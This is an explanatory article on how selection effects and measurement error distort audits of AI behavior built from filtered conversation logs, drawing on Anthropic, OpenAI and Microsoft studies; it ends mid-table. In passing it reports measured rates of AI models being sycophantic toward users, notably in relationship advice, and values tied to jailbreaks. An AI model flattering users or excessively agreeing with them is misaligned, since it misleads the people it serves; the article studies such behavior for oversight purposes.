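# Selection effects in audits of AI behavior based on filtered conversation logs

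## How conversation-log audits work and where conversations are lost

A log audit estimates how a deployed AI model behaves from records of its real conversations. The auditor first draws a sample from production traffic, which is every conversation the deployed model has with its users. The auditor then usually narrows the sample to conversations in which the behavior could occur. A grader, which is a language model prompted to label conversations for a behavior or topic, reads the remaining conversations. The auditor adds up the labels to get the published result, such as the percentage of conversations in which the model resisted its users.

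Each step loses some conversations. The company may withhold its business customers' conversations, the sample may come from a single week, and the filter may remove conversations that should have been kept. These losses matter mainly when the lost conversations differ from the rest in the behavior under study. The result is then wrong, and more data from the same source won't correct it. An error caused by how cases got into a study is called a selection effect. Survey researchers faced this problem long before chatbots, with households that had no telephone and people who declined to answer, and their framework for it fits conversation logs fairly well.

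### Why companies audit real conversations

Developers test a model before release with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, call such tests valuable but limited, because they catch only the problems that someone thought to look for. The paper, from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives examples of problems that surfaced only in real use. In one, many automated accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

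Logs also show how often something happens in real use. A test with 500 invented prompts can show that a model gives in to flattery, but not how often real users flatter it. However, auditors using logs can't give every model the same prompts, as they can in a test, because users choose the prompts. A rate taken from logs therefore depends on both how the model behaves and what users ask. If many new users arrived with homework questions, the share of refusals could fall without any change to the model.

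Log audits also cannot assess a model before release. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) note in *Values in the Wild* that their method needs a large volume of usage data, and they present it as a complement to pre-release testing. Anthropic's summary of the study, also titled *Values in the wild*, describes this dependence on real use as partly a strength, since it may expose problems that earlier tests miss. The study found rare clusters of replies expressing values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic thinks most likely came from jailbreaks, tricks that users employ to get around a model's safeguards.

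### How Anthropic's tool turns conversations into totals

People tell chatbots about their health, their money and their employers' plans, so a company cannot simply hand the transcripts to its researchers. Anthropic built Clio ("Claude insights and observations") to study conversations without doing that. The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

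The tool takes a random sample of conversations and has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Anthropic calls each question a facet. A facet can be open-ended ("what task is the user working on?") or offer fixed choices, and some facets, such as the number of turns, need only a simple program. For fixed choices and numbers, the tool tallies the answers. Open-ended answers take a longer route:

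1. Claude writes a short summary that answers the question, under instructions to omit private details.
2. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, or clusters.
4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description for it.
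5. The tool discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the surviving clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes down to thousands of narrow ones.

Researchers see only the cluster descriptions and counts, not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of this process on 5,000 conversations. By their rating scale, about 10 percent of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

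They also tested the tool on 19,476 artificial chats covering 20 known topics, and it put 94 percent of them under the right topic. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, the figure was 84 percent. Both figures measure only how well the tool sorts by topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about the model's behavior or the user's feelings, which the original paper did not validate. It also advises against using the size of an open-ended cluster to measure how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and one topic can be split among several. For prevalence, Anthropic recommends questions with fixed categories.

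An audit that uses this tool will miss a pattern that appears in only a handful of conversations, because the pattern falls below the minimum cluster size. Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Errors in a question's wording are also hard to catch, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), because nobody can go back and read the conversations behind an odd category.

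The sampling method also affects an audit's results. For some analyses in the 2024 paper, Anthropic drew individual replies at random and then kept one per conversation. For others it drew whole conversations, which gives each conversation the same chance of selection. Drawing replies favors long conversations. When the sample is a small part of the traffic, a conversation with twenty replies is nearly twenty times as likely to be selected as one with a single reply. If a model behaves differently late in a long exchange, the two methods will produce different results from the same logs.

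The tool handles large volumes of conversations very well. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so samples in the hundreds of thousands are routine. Samples that large can lead readers to trust a result more than its coverage justifies.

### The running example: "Values in the Wild"

*Values in the Wild*, which Anthropic published in April 2025, is among the best documented log audits. Huang and colleagues studied which values Claude expresses in practice. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. If a student asks for career advice, for example, Claude may favor financial security over personal fulfillment, or the reverse, without saying so.

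The audit began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The conversations took place from February 18 to 25, 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 91.0 percent of them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus made up the rest.

The next step was an inclusion filter, a rule or classifier that decides which sampled conversations an auditor analyzes. The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to rate each conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. Their prompt included "What's the capital of France?" as an example of the most objective level and "Should I become a vegetarian?" as an example of the most subjective. They kept the two most subjective levels because they reasoned that values rarely show in answers to factual questions. This removed 391,790 conversations and left 308,210, or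 44.0 percent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded each remaining conversation. It listed the values the AI expressed and those the user stated outright. It also chose one of seven descriptions of how the AI responded to the user's values, ranging from strong support through reframing to strong resistance, with an option for conversations in which the user expressed none. The lists contained 3,307 distinct AI values. The researchers used an algorithm to group them into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, and edited the names by hand.

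"Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9 percent and "transparency" in 17.4 percent. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 percent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 percent, mostly when users wanted content that Anthropic's rules prohibit. These percentages are all shares of the 308,210 subjective conversations, so conversations that the filter removed are excluded from both the counts and the total.

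The researchers drew three more samples, from February 27 to March 6, for side analyses. They needed one of these because the privacy tool returns only totals and could cross only two attributes at a time, such as the user's values with the AI's. To add response type as a third, they sorted a new sample of 1.5 million conversations by response type and analyzed each group separately. The filter passed 42.8 percent of conversations in that sample, 43.1 percent in a sample of Claude 3.7 Sonnet conversations, and 62.1 percent in a much smaller sample of 14,841 Claude 3 Opus conversations.

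Anthropic has since replaced the models in the study, so the 2025 percentages are out of date. A July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, covers Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The earlier study is still a useful example because it reports its prompts, the number of conversations before and after filtering, and the results of its checks, so readers can follow the loss of conversations from step to step.

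### Total survey error

Total survey error is a framework from survey methodology that sorts the sources of error in an estimate by the step that introduces them. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the version by Robert Groves and coauthors, which has two branches, representation and measurement.

The representation branch concerns which cases end up in the data. The target population is the full set of people or conversations that a claim is about. The sampling frame is the set of cases that could have been drawn into the sample, such as the list of numbers for a telephone survey. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population, such as people with no telephone. Groves and coauthors stress that this error exists before anyone draws a sample, so even a survey of every number on the list would contain it. Drawing a sample adds sampling error,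 since a few thousand households will never match the whole list exactly. Some of those sampled then refuse to take part, which causes nonresponse error. Finally, researchers often reweight the answers to make up for groups that are underrepresented in the sample, and the weights can introduce more error.

The measurement branch concerns what the researcher records about each case. The researcher starts with a concept, such as approval of a president, and turns it into a question. The respondent answers, and someone codes and cleans the answer into a number. The question may fail to capture the concept, which is a problem of validity. The respondent may misremember the answer or give a flattering one. A coder may put the answer in the wrong category.

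An audit's estimate depends on both which conversations are selected and how they are graded, and doing one well doesn't correct errors in the other. If the selected conversations don't represent the ones the audit is meant to describe, the estimate can be wrong even when every grade is correct.

Sen and colleagues adapted the framework to digital traces, the posts, clicks and searches that people leave on online platforms. Unlike survey answers, traces are not responses to a researcher's questions. The platform serves as the sampling frame, and a researcher may have access to all of it, so sampling error shrinks or disappears. But people who never joined the platform leave no traces on it, which they call platform coverage error. The platform's design and customs also shape what people write, which they call platform affordances error. For example, they note that people who worry about privacy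 behave differently. Chatbot users may do the same if they suspect that the company will study their conversations.

A researcher who wants to measure approval of the US president from online activity might collect searches containing "Trump". This would include searches for "playing a trump card" and miss people who typed only "the president". Missing searches are the more serious problem, because the researcher can remove irrelevant ones later but can recover missing ones only by collecting the data again. If the people who typed "the president" were mostly of one age group, this measurement error would also cause a representation error, because the data would underrepresent that group. Sampling online traces, such as posts, instead of people adds a further distortion, because people who post more are more likely to be included.

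Sen and colleagues were writing about studies of people. In an audit of an AI model's behavior, the record contains both a user's message and the model's reply, and the audit studies the reply. The user's message serves as the survey question, except that users write their messages for their own purposes. Leaving out a group of users therefore also leaves out the questions they ask. For example, an audit without business customers has little evidence of how the model handles the work that businesses give it.

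With that change, the steps of the running example fit the framework as follows. Sen and colleagues called their adaptation TED-On.

| Step in the study | Survey term for the error | TED-On term | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a "value" as a consideration that appears to shape a reply | Validity | Construct definition | The definition takes in routine politeness and professionalism |
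| Use Claude.ai Free and Pro conversations from February 18–25, 2025 | Coverage error | Platform coverage error | Business customers, API users and all other weeks have no chance of selection |
| Draw 700,000 conversations at random | Sampling error | User selection error | Chance variation; heavy users supply more of the conversations |
| Keep the 308,210 that the filter rates subjective | Coverage error, at a second and narrower frame | Trace reduction error | Value-laden conversations may be among the 391,790 removed |
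| Label each conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Processing error (coding) | Trace augmentation error | The grader credits the AI with values it was only writing about, as in a prayer composed on request |
| Drop rare values, cluster the rest, edit the names | Processing error (editing) | Trace measurement error | Uncommon values disappear and distinct ones merge |
| Report percentages | Adjustment error | Adjustment error | Plain percentages leave the earlier gaps uncorrected |

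The comparison with surveys is imperfect in places. Surveys have no close equivalent of a classifier that includes or excludes people based on the answers they have already given.

The study also shows how measurement alone can change a result. Users expressed values in 45.1 percent of the subjective conversations according to one set of labels, and in 64.3 percent according to another. Both sets describe the same 308,210 conversations, so selection cannot explain the gap. One prompt limited the grader to values that the user stated explicitly, while the other also included values that the user "strongly implies".

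### Errors that shrink with size and errors that do not

Random sampling error is the part of the framework that statisticians understand best, and it is the only part that a larger sample reliably cures. For a rate p in a simple random sample of n conversations, the usual 95 percent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 3.0 percent rate of strong resistance, measured across 308,210 conversations, has a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider because one user can contribute several similar conversations. Even so, chance adds negligible uncertainty to the rate.

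Selection error follows a different formula. Suppose that a share W of the target population has no way into the data. Write p_in for the rate among the conversations that can get in and p_out for the rate among those that cannot. The true rate is (1 − W) × p_in + W × p_out, and subtracting it from p_in gives

error = W × (p_in − p_out)

In this expression, the error depends on how much data is missing and how different the missing data is, but not on the sample size n. The available logs don't directly show how much is missing or how different it is.

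Some invented numbers show what happens when the errors combine. Let 30 percent of conversations lie outside the frame, and let the model strongly resist users in 3 percent of the conversations inside it and 6 percent of those outside. The true rate is 3.9 percent. An auditor who samples only from inside the frame will report about 3.0 percent, with these intervals:

| Sample size | 95 percent interval | Contains the true 3.9 percent? |
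|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.1 to 4.9 | Yes |
| 3,000 | 2.4 to 3.6 | No |
| 308,210 | 2.94 to 3.06 | No |

The estimate is equally wrong in all three rows. The small sample's interval is wide enough to show that the estimate could be far off, but the large sample's is narrow and centered on the wrong number.

Some measurement errors also do not shrink as the sample grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the idea of total survey error to language-model graders and calls it "total evaluation error". Messing had three grader models rate the safety of 141 chatbot replies under several wordings of the prompt. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8 percent of the variation in the average rating. Adding the graders' differences on particular replies and particular prompts raised the figure to 73 percent. Rating more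 replies with the same grader does not reduce the error from the choice of grader, and in Messing's simulations the conventional 95 percent interval contained the true value less often as the number of replies grew. Huang and colleagues used a single grader model, with one main prompt for each kind of label, so a margin of 0.06 points does not include the variation between graders.

### Sensitivity and specificity

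A grader and an inclusion filter are both classifiers. A single accuracy figure describes a classifier poorly, so it is better to use sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. Both are calculated from a table with four cells, shown here with invented counts for 1,000 conversations. The model actually resisted the user in 100 of them.

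| | Resistance occurred | No resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Grader reports resistance | 80 (caught) | 45 (false alarms) |
| Grader reports none | 20 (missed) | 855 (correctly left out) |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The grader's sensitivity is 80 percent (80 of 100), and its specificity is 95 percent (855 of 900). Its overall accuracy is 93.5 percent (935 of 1,000), but it misses one true case in five and flags resistance in 125 conversations when the real number is 100.

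The problem is worse for rare behaviors. If resistance occurs in only 30 of the 1,000 conversations, the same grader correctly flags 24 of them and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 970. The measured rate is then roughly 7 percent instead of the true 3 percent, and two thirds of the flagged conversations contain no resistance. When a behavior is this rare, a small shortfall in specificity distorts the measured rate more than a large shortfall in sensitivity.

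When a grader misses a case, the conversation stays in the data with the wrong label, so an auditor with access to the transcripts can find it by rechecking a sample. This check can't find cases that a filter missed, because the filter has already removed those conversations from the analysis. To find them, the auditor has to search the discarded conversations.

Huang and colleagues tested both of their classifiers, the filter and the grader, against human judgment. Six reviewers read conversations that users had submitted as feedback, 90 for the filter and 80 for the grader. The filter's decision to keep or drop a conversation matched the reviewers' in 97.8 percent of cases (±3.6 points), and the grader's label for how the AI responded to the user's values matched in 90.0 percent (±6.7 points). These rates measure overall agreement and do not separate sensitivity from specificity. If strong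 resistance was as common among the 80 conversations as in the main result, the reviewers saw only two or three examples of it, too few to estimate how many such cases the grader misses.

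## Choosing the population and the rate to be estimated

Before looking for selection effects, an auditor has to decide which rate to estimate and for which population. "How often does the model resist its users?" is too vague, because the correct answer depends on whether the audit counts conversations, single replies or people, whether it covers a week or a year, and whether it includes all use of the model or only conversations in which users voice an opinion.

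The estimand, or target quantity, is the exact quantity a researcher wants to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that every quantitative study should state this quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model. An auditor who doesn't do this tends to estimate whatever is easiest to compute. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for swapping a hard question for an easier one with a different meaning. For example, a log audit meant to learn how a model treats people who disagree with it might end up reporting how many of one week's consumer chats received a certain label.

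### What "23.4 percent of conversations" means

The 23.4 percent that Huang and colleagues reported for "helpfulness" is a share of subjective conversations only. Other denominators give different figures from the same labels:

| Denominator | "Helpfulness" | Strong resistance |
|---|---|---|
| All 700,000 sampled conversations | at least 10.3% | at least 1.3% |
| The 308,210 subjective conversations | 23.4% | 3.0% |
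| Subjective conversations in which the user expressed values | not published | 4.7% |
| All the AI values that the grader listed | about 5.9% | does not apply |

The figures for all 700,000 conversations are minimums because the researchers did not grade the ones the filter removed. The true share for helpfulness could be far above 10.3 percent, since a grader would probably also see helpfulness in many replies to factual questions.

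The paper's percentages for the six types of response to a user's values add up to 64.3, not 100, so they are shares of all subjective conversations. Dividing 3.0 by 0.643 gives 4.7 percent, the rate among users who expressed a value. This figure is easy to miss because the paper introduces the response types with the phrase "When human values were present (64.3% of conversations)", which suggests that the percentages after it are shares of only those conversations.

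The 5.9 percent figure is a share of all value mentions and follows from the average of 4.0 AI values per conversation. The paper uses the same denominator for its five broad categories, the largest of which is "practical values" at 31.4 percent. The share of conversations with at least one practical value is probably much higher.

All of these rates are legitimate, but they suit different questions. The 4.7 percent rate is the one to use for studying how Claude reacts when users bring up their values. Estimating how much of Claude's total traffic involves a clash requires a rate for all conversations, and the study gives only a minimum for that.

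### Share of traffic times rate in each context

In a traffic rate, meaning a rate over all of a model's use, an auditor can separate the users' part from the model's by dividing the traffic into contexts, such as coding help and relationship advice, that don't overlap and together cover everything. Then

traffic rate = Σ (share of traffic in context c) × (rate in context c)

where Σ means adding up over all the contexts. The shares depend mostly on users, and the rates within contexts depend mostly on the model.

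Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them. In relationship conversations, which made up 12 percent of the total, the rate was 25 percent. Relationships therefore contributed 0.12 × 25 = 3 of the 9 percentage points, and the rate in the other conversations was about 6.8 percent. If the relationship share doubled and Claude behaved as before, the overall rate would rise to about 11.2 percent.

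Overall and topic-specific figures are both useful. The rate of sycophancy was 38 percent in conversations about spirituality and 25 percent in those about relationships, but Anthropic focused its training work on relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations. The number of sycophantic conversations on a topic is the topic's share of all conversations times its sycophancy rate, multiplied by the total number of conversations. For a user about to ask for relationship advice, however, the 25 percent rate is more informative than the overall rate of 9 percent.

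A problem can be very rare in overall traffic and still be substantial in a particular context. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's models showed "moderate bias" on emotionally charged prompts in a test of about 500 questions. In a sample of real traffic, fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. OpenAI credits both the rarity of politically slanted questions and the robustness of the model, but the traffic rate alone can't show how much each contributes. If, hypothetically, one reply in 1,000 dealt with politics, a traffic rate just under 0.01 percent would be compatible with bias in nearly 10 percent of political replies. The test doesn't provide the actual rate among political replies, because its results are average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and its prompts are deliberately harder than usual.

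The same pattern appears in *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that risk distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations overall, but the rate was substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle.

Rates within a context still depend partly on users, because a context like "relationship advice" covers everything from choosing a gift to leaving a spouse. Narrower contexts reduce this problem but contain fewer conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues narrow the context as far as possible in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They keep each real conversation fixed up to a user's message and have a new model write the next reply.

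### How the better model can have the worse rate

Comparing two models by their traffic rates can put them in the wrong order. In this invented example, model A misbehaves less often than model B in both casual and sensitive conversations:

| | A: share of traffic | A: rate | B: share of traffic | B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 50% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| Sensitive | 50% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
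| Overall | 100% | 5.5% | 100% | 3.0% |

A's overall rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 percent, and B's is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.0 percent. A looks almost twice as bad because half of its users' conversations are sensitive, compared with a tenth of B's. If B had A's traffic, its rate would be 7.0 percent.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It arises when someone combines rates from groups of different sizes and ignores the sizes. It involves no contradiction, as *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains.

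In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed splitting such a difference into one part that comes from the rates within groups and another that comes from the make-up of the populations. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) places her method in the history of comparing death rates between populations of different ages. A symmetric version uses the average of the two populations as the weights. Here the average shares are 70 percent casual and 30 percent sensitive, so the behavior part is 0.7 × (1 − 2) + 0.3 × (10 − 12) = −1.3 points. The traffic part uses the average rates, 1.5 and 11 percent, and is −0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 11 = +3.8 points. A behaves better, which lowers its rate by 1.3 points relative to the other model, but its traffic raises it by 3.8 points, giving the observed difference of 2.5 points. Auditors can also reweight both models to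 a common mix of contexts before comparing them.

The same arithmetic can test Anthropic's claim that pushback is one reason for the high sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21 percent of these conversations, against an average of 15 percent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. At those rates, the six extra points of pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy. Even if Claude were sycophantic in every conversation with pushback and in no others, the extra pushback would add only six points. The gap in sycophancy is about 18 points, so most of it must come from Claude being more sycophantic in relationship conversations with pushback, in those without it, or in both.

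Huang and colleagues' comparison of three models contains a partial reversal in real data. The table gives the rate of strong resistance among subjective conversations:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

For the two individual tasks, the 3.5 Sonnet column uses the study's main sample, in which 91 percent of conversations were with that model. Opus resisted users three to five times as often overall, but less often in both tasks that the researchers matched across models. This is partly because software development, where resistance is very rare, made up less of Opus's traffic than academic and creative writing did.

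This doesn't show that Opus resists less than the Sonnet models in general. Its overall rate of 9.5 percent is higher than its rate in either matched task, so its rate in the other conversations, which the study didn't match, must be above 9.5 percent. The Opus figure for creative writing also comes from only about 1,400 conversations, so its margin of error is roughly 1.4 points. The safest reading is that the 9.5 percent reflects both how people used Opus and how it behaves.

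### Conversations, turns and users

In a log audit, the unit that a rate counts can be a turn (a user's message and the model's reply), a whole conversation, or a user. The results differ when heavy users of the model have different experiences from light users.

Suppose that ten heavy users have 50 conversations each and the model misbehaves in 1 percent of them. Another 90 light users have two conversations each, with a rate of 5 percent. These invented numbers give three answers:

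- **Per conversation:** the heavy users have 500 conversations with 5 cases, and the light users have 180 with 9 cases. The rate is 14 out of 680, or about 2.1 percent.
- **Averaged over users:** each person's rate counts equally, so the result is (10 × 1 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 4.6 percent.
- **Users affected at least once:** if cases occur independently, about 39.5 percent of heavy users and 9.8 percent of light users see at least one. The total is about 12.7 percent of users.

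The light users have the higher rate, but a heavy user is four times as likely to run into the problem at some point. An auditor interested in the quality of a typical user's conversations would choose the average over users. For a harm that matters even if it happens only once, such as dangerous medical advice, the share of users affected is more relevant.

Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that randomize whole hospitals or villages. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an average over participants from an average over clusters, and notes that the two can differ when outcomes depend on cluster size. In a log audit, each user is a cluster and that user's conversations are its members. An analysis designed to estimate one average may give a biased estimate of the other.

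OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates per user and per message. The company estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages. The user rates are several times as large because one such message is enough for a person to count, however many other messages they send. The user rates also depend on the period, since more users would qualify over a month than over a week. The two suicide rates use different criteria as well. The user rate, 0.15 percent, covers people whose conversations had explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message rate, 0.05 percent, also covers implicit signs.

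Some samples give rates that are neither quite per conversation nor quite averaged over users. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations and then "filtered for unique users", which left about 639,000. The filter stops frequent users from counting many times, but they were still more likely to be in the sample.

The rate per conversation also depends on conversation length. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of turns, independently each time, then about 3.9 percent of four-turn conversations and 5.9 percent of six-turn conversations contain at least one case. An auditor who counts conversations would record an increase of about 50 percent if conversations went from four turns to six, even if the model behaved the same way.

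### Two samples from Bing Copilot

Conversations became longer in the logs of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied people who began using it between April and September 2024. They drew two samples from the same logs to learn both how overall use was changing and whether individuals were changing how they used it.

The overall sample contains about 1,000 random Copilot conversations from each day, 175,061 in all. It shows what people were doing with Copilot in April and in September, but not how any one person's use changed between months. A plain average over the sample gives equal weight to each day rather than to each conversation, because busy and quiet days contributed about the same number of conversations.

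To follow individuals, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped Copilot users by the number of days on which they were active. They took about 250 users who were active on one day, 250 who were active on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more, and included every conversation those users had. This stratified sample contained 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users. It provides enough frequent users to study, although most people used Copilot on only a few days. Its raw totals don't represent users as a whole, because by design about half of the sampled users were active on 26 days or more. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore compared groups with similar activity, averaging first within each day, then over each user's days, then over the users in a group.

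In the daily sample, the number of user messages per conversation rose by about half. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of conversations, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. One possible explanation is that people were learning to use the chatbot for harder tasks.

In the user sample, individuals' habits hardly changed, and among moderately active users the number of messages per conversation fell. Individuals' messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex over their time with Copilot. Changes at the population level were about three times as large as those within individuals, and differences between frequent and occasional users, which were present from the start, were about ten times as large. The overall trend came mainly from new arrivals, who used Copilot differently from people who had joined earlier.

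The study's logs didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers counted people as new if they had been absent from January to March. The Copilot findings also come from a single product in 2024, and they concern how people used Copilot rather than how it behaved. They still matter for an audit of behavior, because new users with different tasks change the shares in the context formula. An auditor tracking a rate over time has to decide whether the population is whoever is using the model at each date or a fixed group of users.

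### Writing down the target before drawing the data

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines an estimand as a quantity that researchers specify before they collect data. Specifying the quantity first also makes sense for log audits, because an auditor who has already seen the results could choose between 1.3, 3.0 and 4.7 percent for strong resistance based on which figure would attract the most attention.

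Clinical trials have a formal model for this. The international guideline ICH E9(R1) lists five attributes that the definition of an estimand should include. Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026), in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, point out that trials of whole groups raise further questions, such as how to weight individuals and groups. For a log audit, a workable procedure is:

1. **Decide on the kind of claim.** A claim about actual use needs a traffic rate. A claim about how a model behaves, or a comparison between models, needs rates within contexts or a common mix of contexts.
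2. **Choose the unit and the event.** State whether the rate counts turns, conversations or users, how much each user counts, and whether one instance in a long conversation is enough.
3. **Name the population.** List the products, account tiers, countries and languages that the claim covers, including any for which no logs are available.
4. **Set the period.** Give the dates that the claim is about, which may be longer than the dates of the sample. A short sample also favors frequent users.
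5. **Specify the model version.** Huang and colleagues mixed four models in order to represent what users encountered that week. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of subjective conversations for the mix and 24.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.
6. **Define the denominator.** If the audit compares models, it is better to define eligible conversations by what the user asked. Otherwise a model's replies can affect which of its conversations count.

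Once the target is written down, the auditor can compare the available data with it. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring what appears in AI-generated answers, explains that if researchers have fixed the population in advance, a different sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not the target. It contrasts this with the case where the sample and its weights define the population, so that changing the weights changes the target.

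An auditor may narrow the target to fit the data, provided that the published claim becomes narrower too. In the running example, the 3.0 percent fits the target "the share of subjective conversations on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans, from February 18 to 25, 2025, in which the Claude model in use strongly resisted the user's values, with each conversation counted once." The researchers drew their sample at random from that week's conversations on those plans, so it represents this population well. If the target were instead all of Claude's conversations in 2025, the sample would leave out every business customer and 51 weeks of the year.

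## Users and products missing from the logs

Companies rarely study all of their own traffic. Business customers' conversations are usually off limits, some individual users refuse permission, and research software can't always process what remains. If the missing conversations belong to the target population, leaving them out causes coverage error. The auditor then needs to know how many are missing and how they differ from the ones in the sampling frame.

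### What OpenAI and Anthropic left out

OpenAI gave an unusually specific list of exclusions in its June 2026 study on predicting misbehavior before release. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organizations
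- API traffic, in which other companies' software sends requests to the model
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't handle

The reported rates best represent, in the paper's words, "this filtered slice of production traffic". The forecasts were also checked against traffic after release, but that traffic came from the same slice, so a forecast could match it closely and still be wrong for Enterprise or API customers.

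Excluding temporary chats and attachments probably matters more than some of the other exclusions. People may choose a temporary chat for a particular conversation because its subject is embarrassing or risky, so the logs can include a person's recipe requests but omit their questions about a drug problem. Without attachments, an audit has little evidence of how often the model misreports figures from users' spreadsheets.

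Deleted conversations cause a different problem because users can delete them after seeing the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 conversations, and that users delete 20 percent of those and 2 percent of the others. The logs would then contain 24 cases in about 975 conversations, a rate of 2.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

Employees test models in ways that customers don't, so it makes sense to leave them out of an audit of public use. For some other studies, employees are the right population. In a separate part of their study, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by employees to predict how a model would behave inside OpenAI.

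Anthropic's samples don't always include API traffic. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), part of a series on how people use Claude for work, covers a million consumer conversations and a million API records. The samples Anthropic drew for outside researchers a few months later had no API traffic.

| Sample | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, February 2025 | Claude.ai Free and Pro plans | Business plans, API |
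| Williams and colleagues, August 2025 to March 2026 | ChatGPT users who allow use of their data for model improvement | Enterprise, API, Codex, Temporary Chats, employees, attachments |
| Appel and colleagues, November 2025 | Claude.ai Free, Pro and Max plans; API | Team and Enterprise plans |
| Anthropic, April and May 2026 | Free, Pro and Max plans, for both Claude.ai and the coding agent Claude Code | Team and Enterprise plans, API |

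The third row shows that a company can study API traffic when it decides to. But Appel and colleagues used only "first-party" traffic, which customers send directly to Anthropic, so they excluded requests that reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Each API record was also a single prompt and reply, with nothing linking it to earlier requests, so an audit of such records can't follow a behavior that develops over several turns.

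### Privacy settings and defaults

Whether an individual user's chats are included can depend on a privacy setting that many users may never have opened. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 privacy documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. OpenAI and Microsoft described ways to opt out, while Meta offered no clear way to do so. Business customers' data is usually excluded by default. OpenAI, for example, left organizations' data out unless they explicitly opted in.

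These settings govern permission to train on conversations, which is separate from permission to study them. Still, researchers sometimes use the training setting to decide which users to include, as Williams and colleagues did for their ChatGPT sample and Anthropic did for its 2026 Claude Code sample.

When a study uses the setting this way, a change in the default changes the sampling frame. Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in until September 2025, when it began to include everyone who had not opted out. An invented example shows what such a switch can do to a reported rate:

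| Users | Share of conversations | Misbehavior per 100,000 | In the frame under opt-in? | In the frame under opt-out? |
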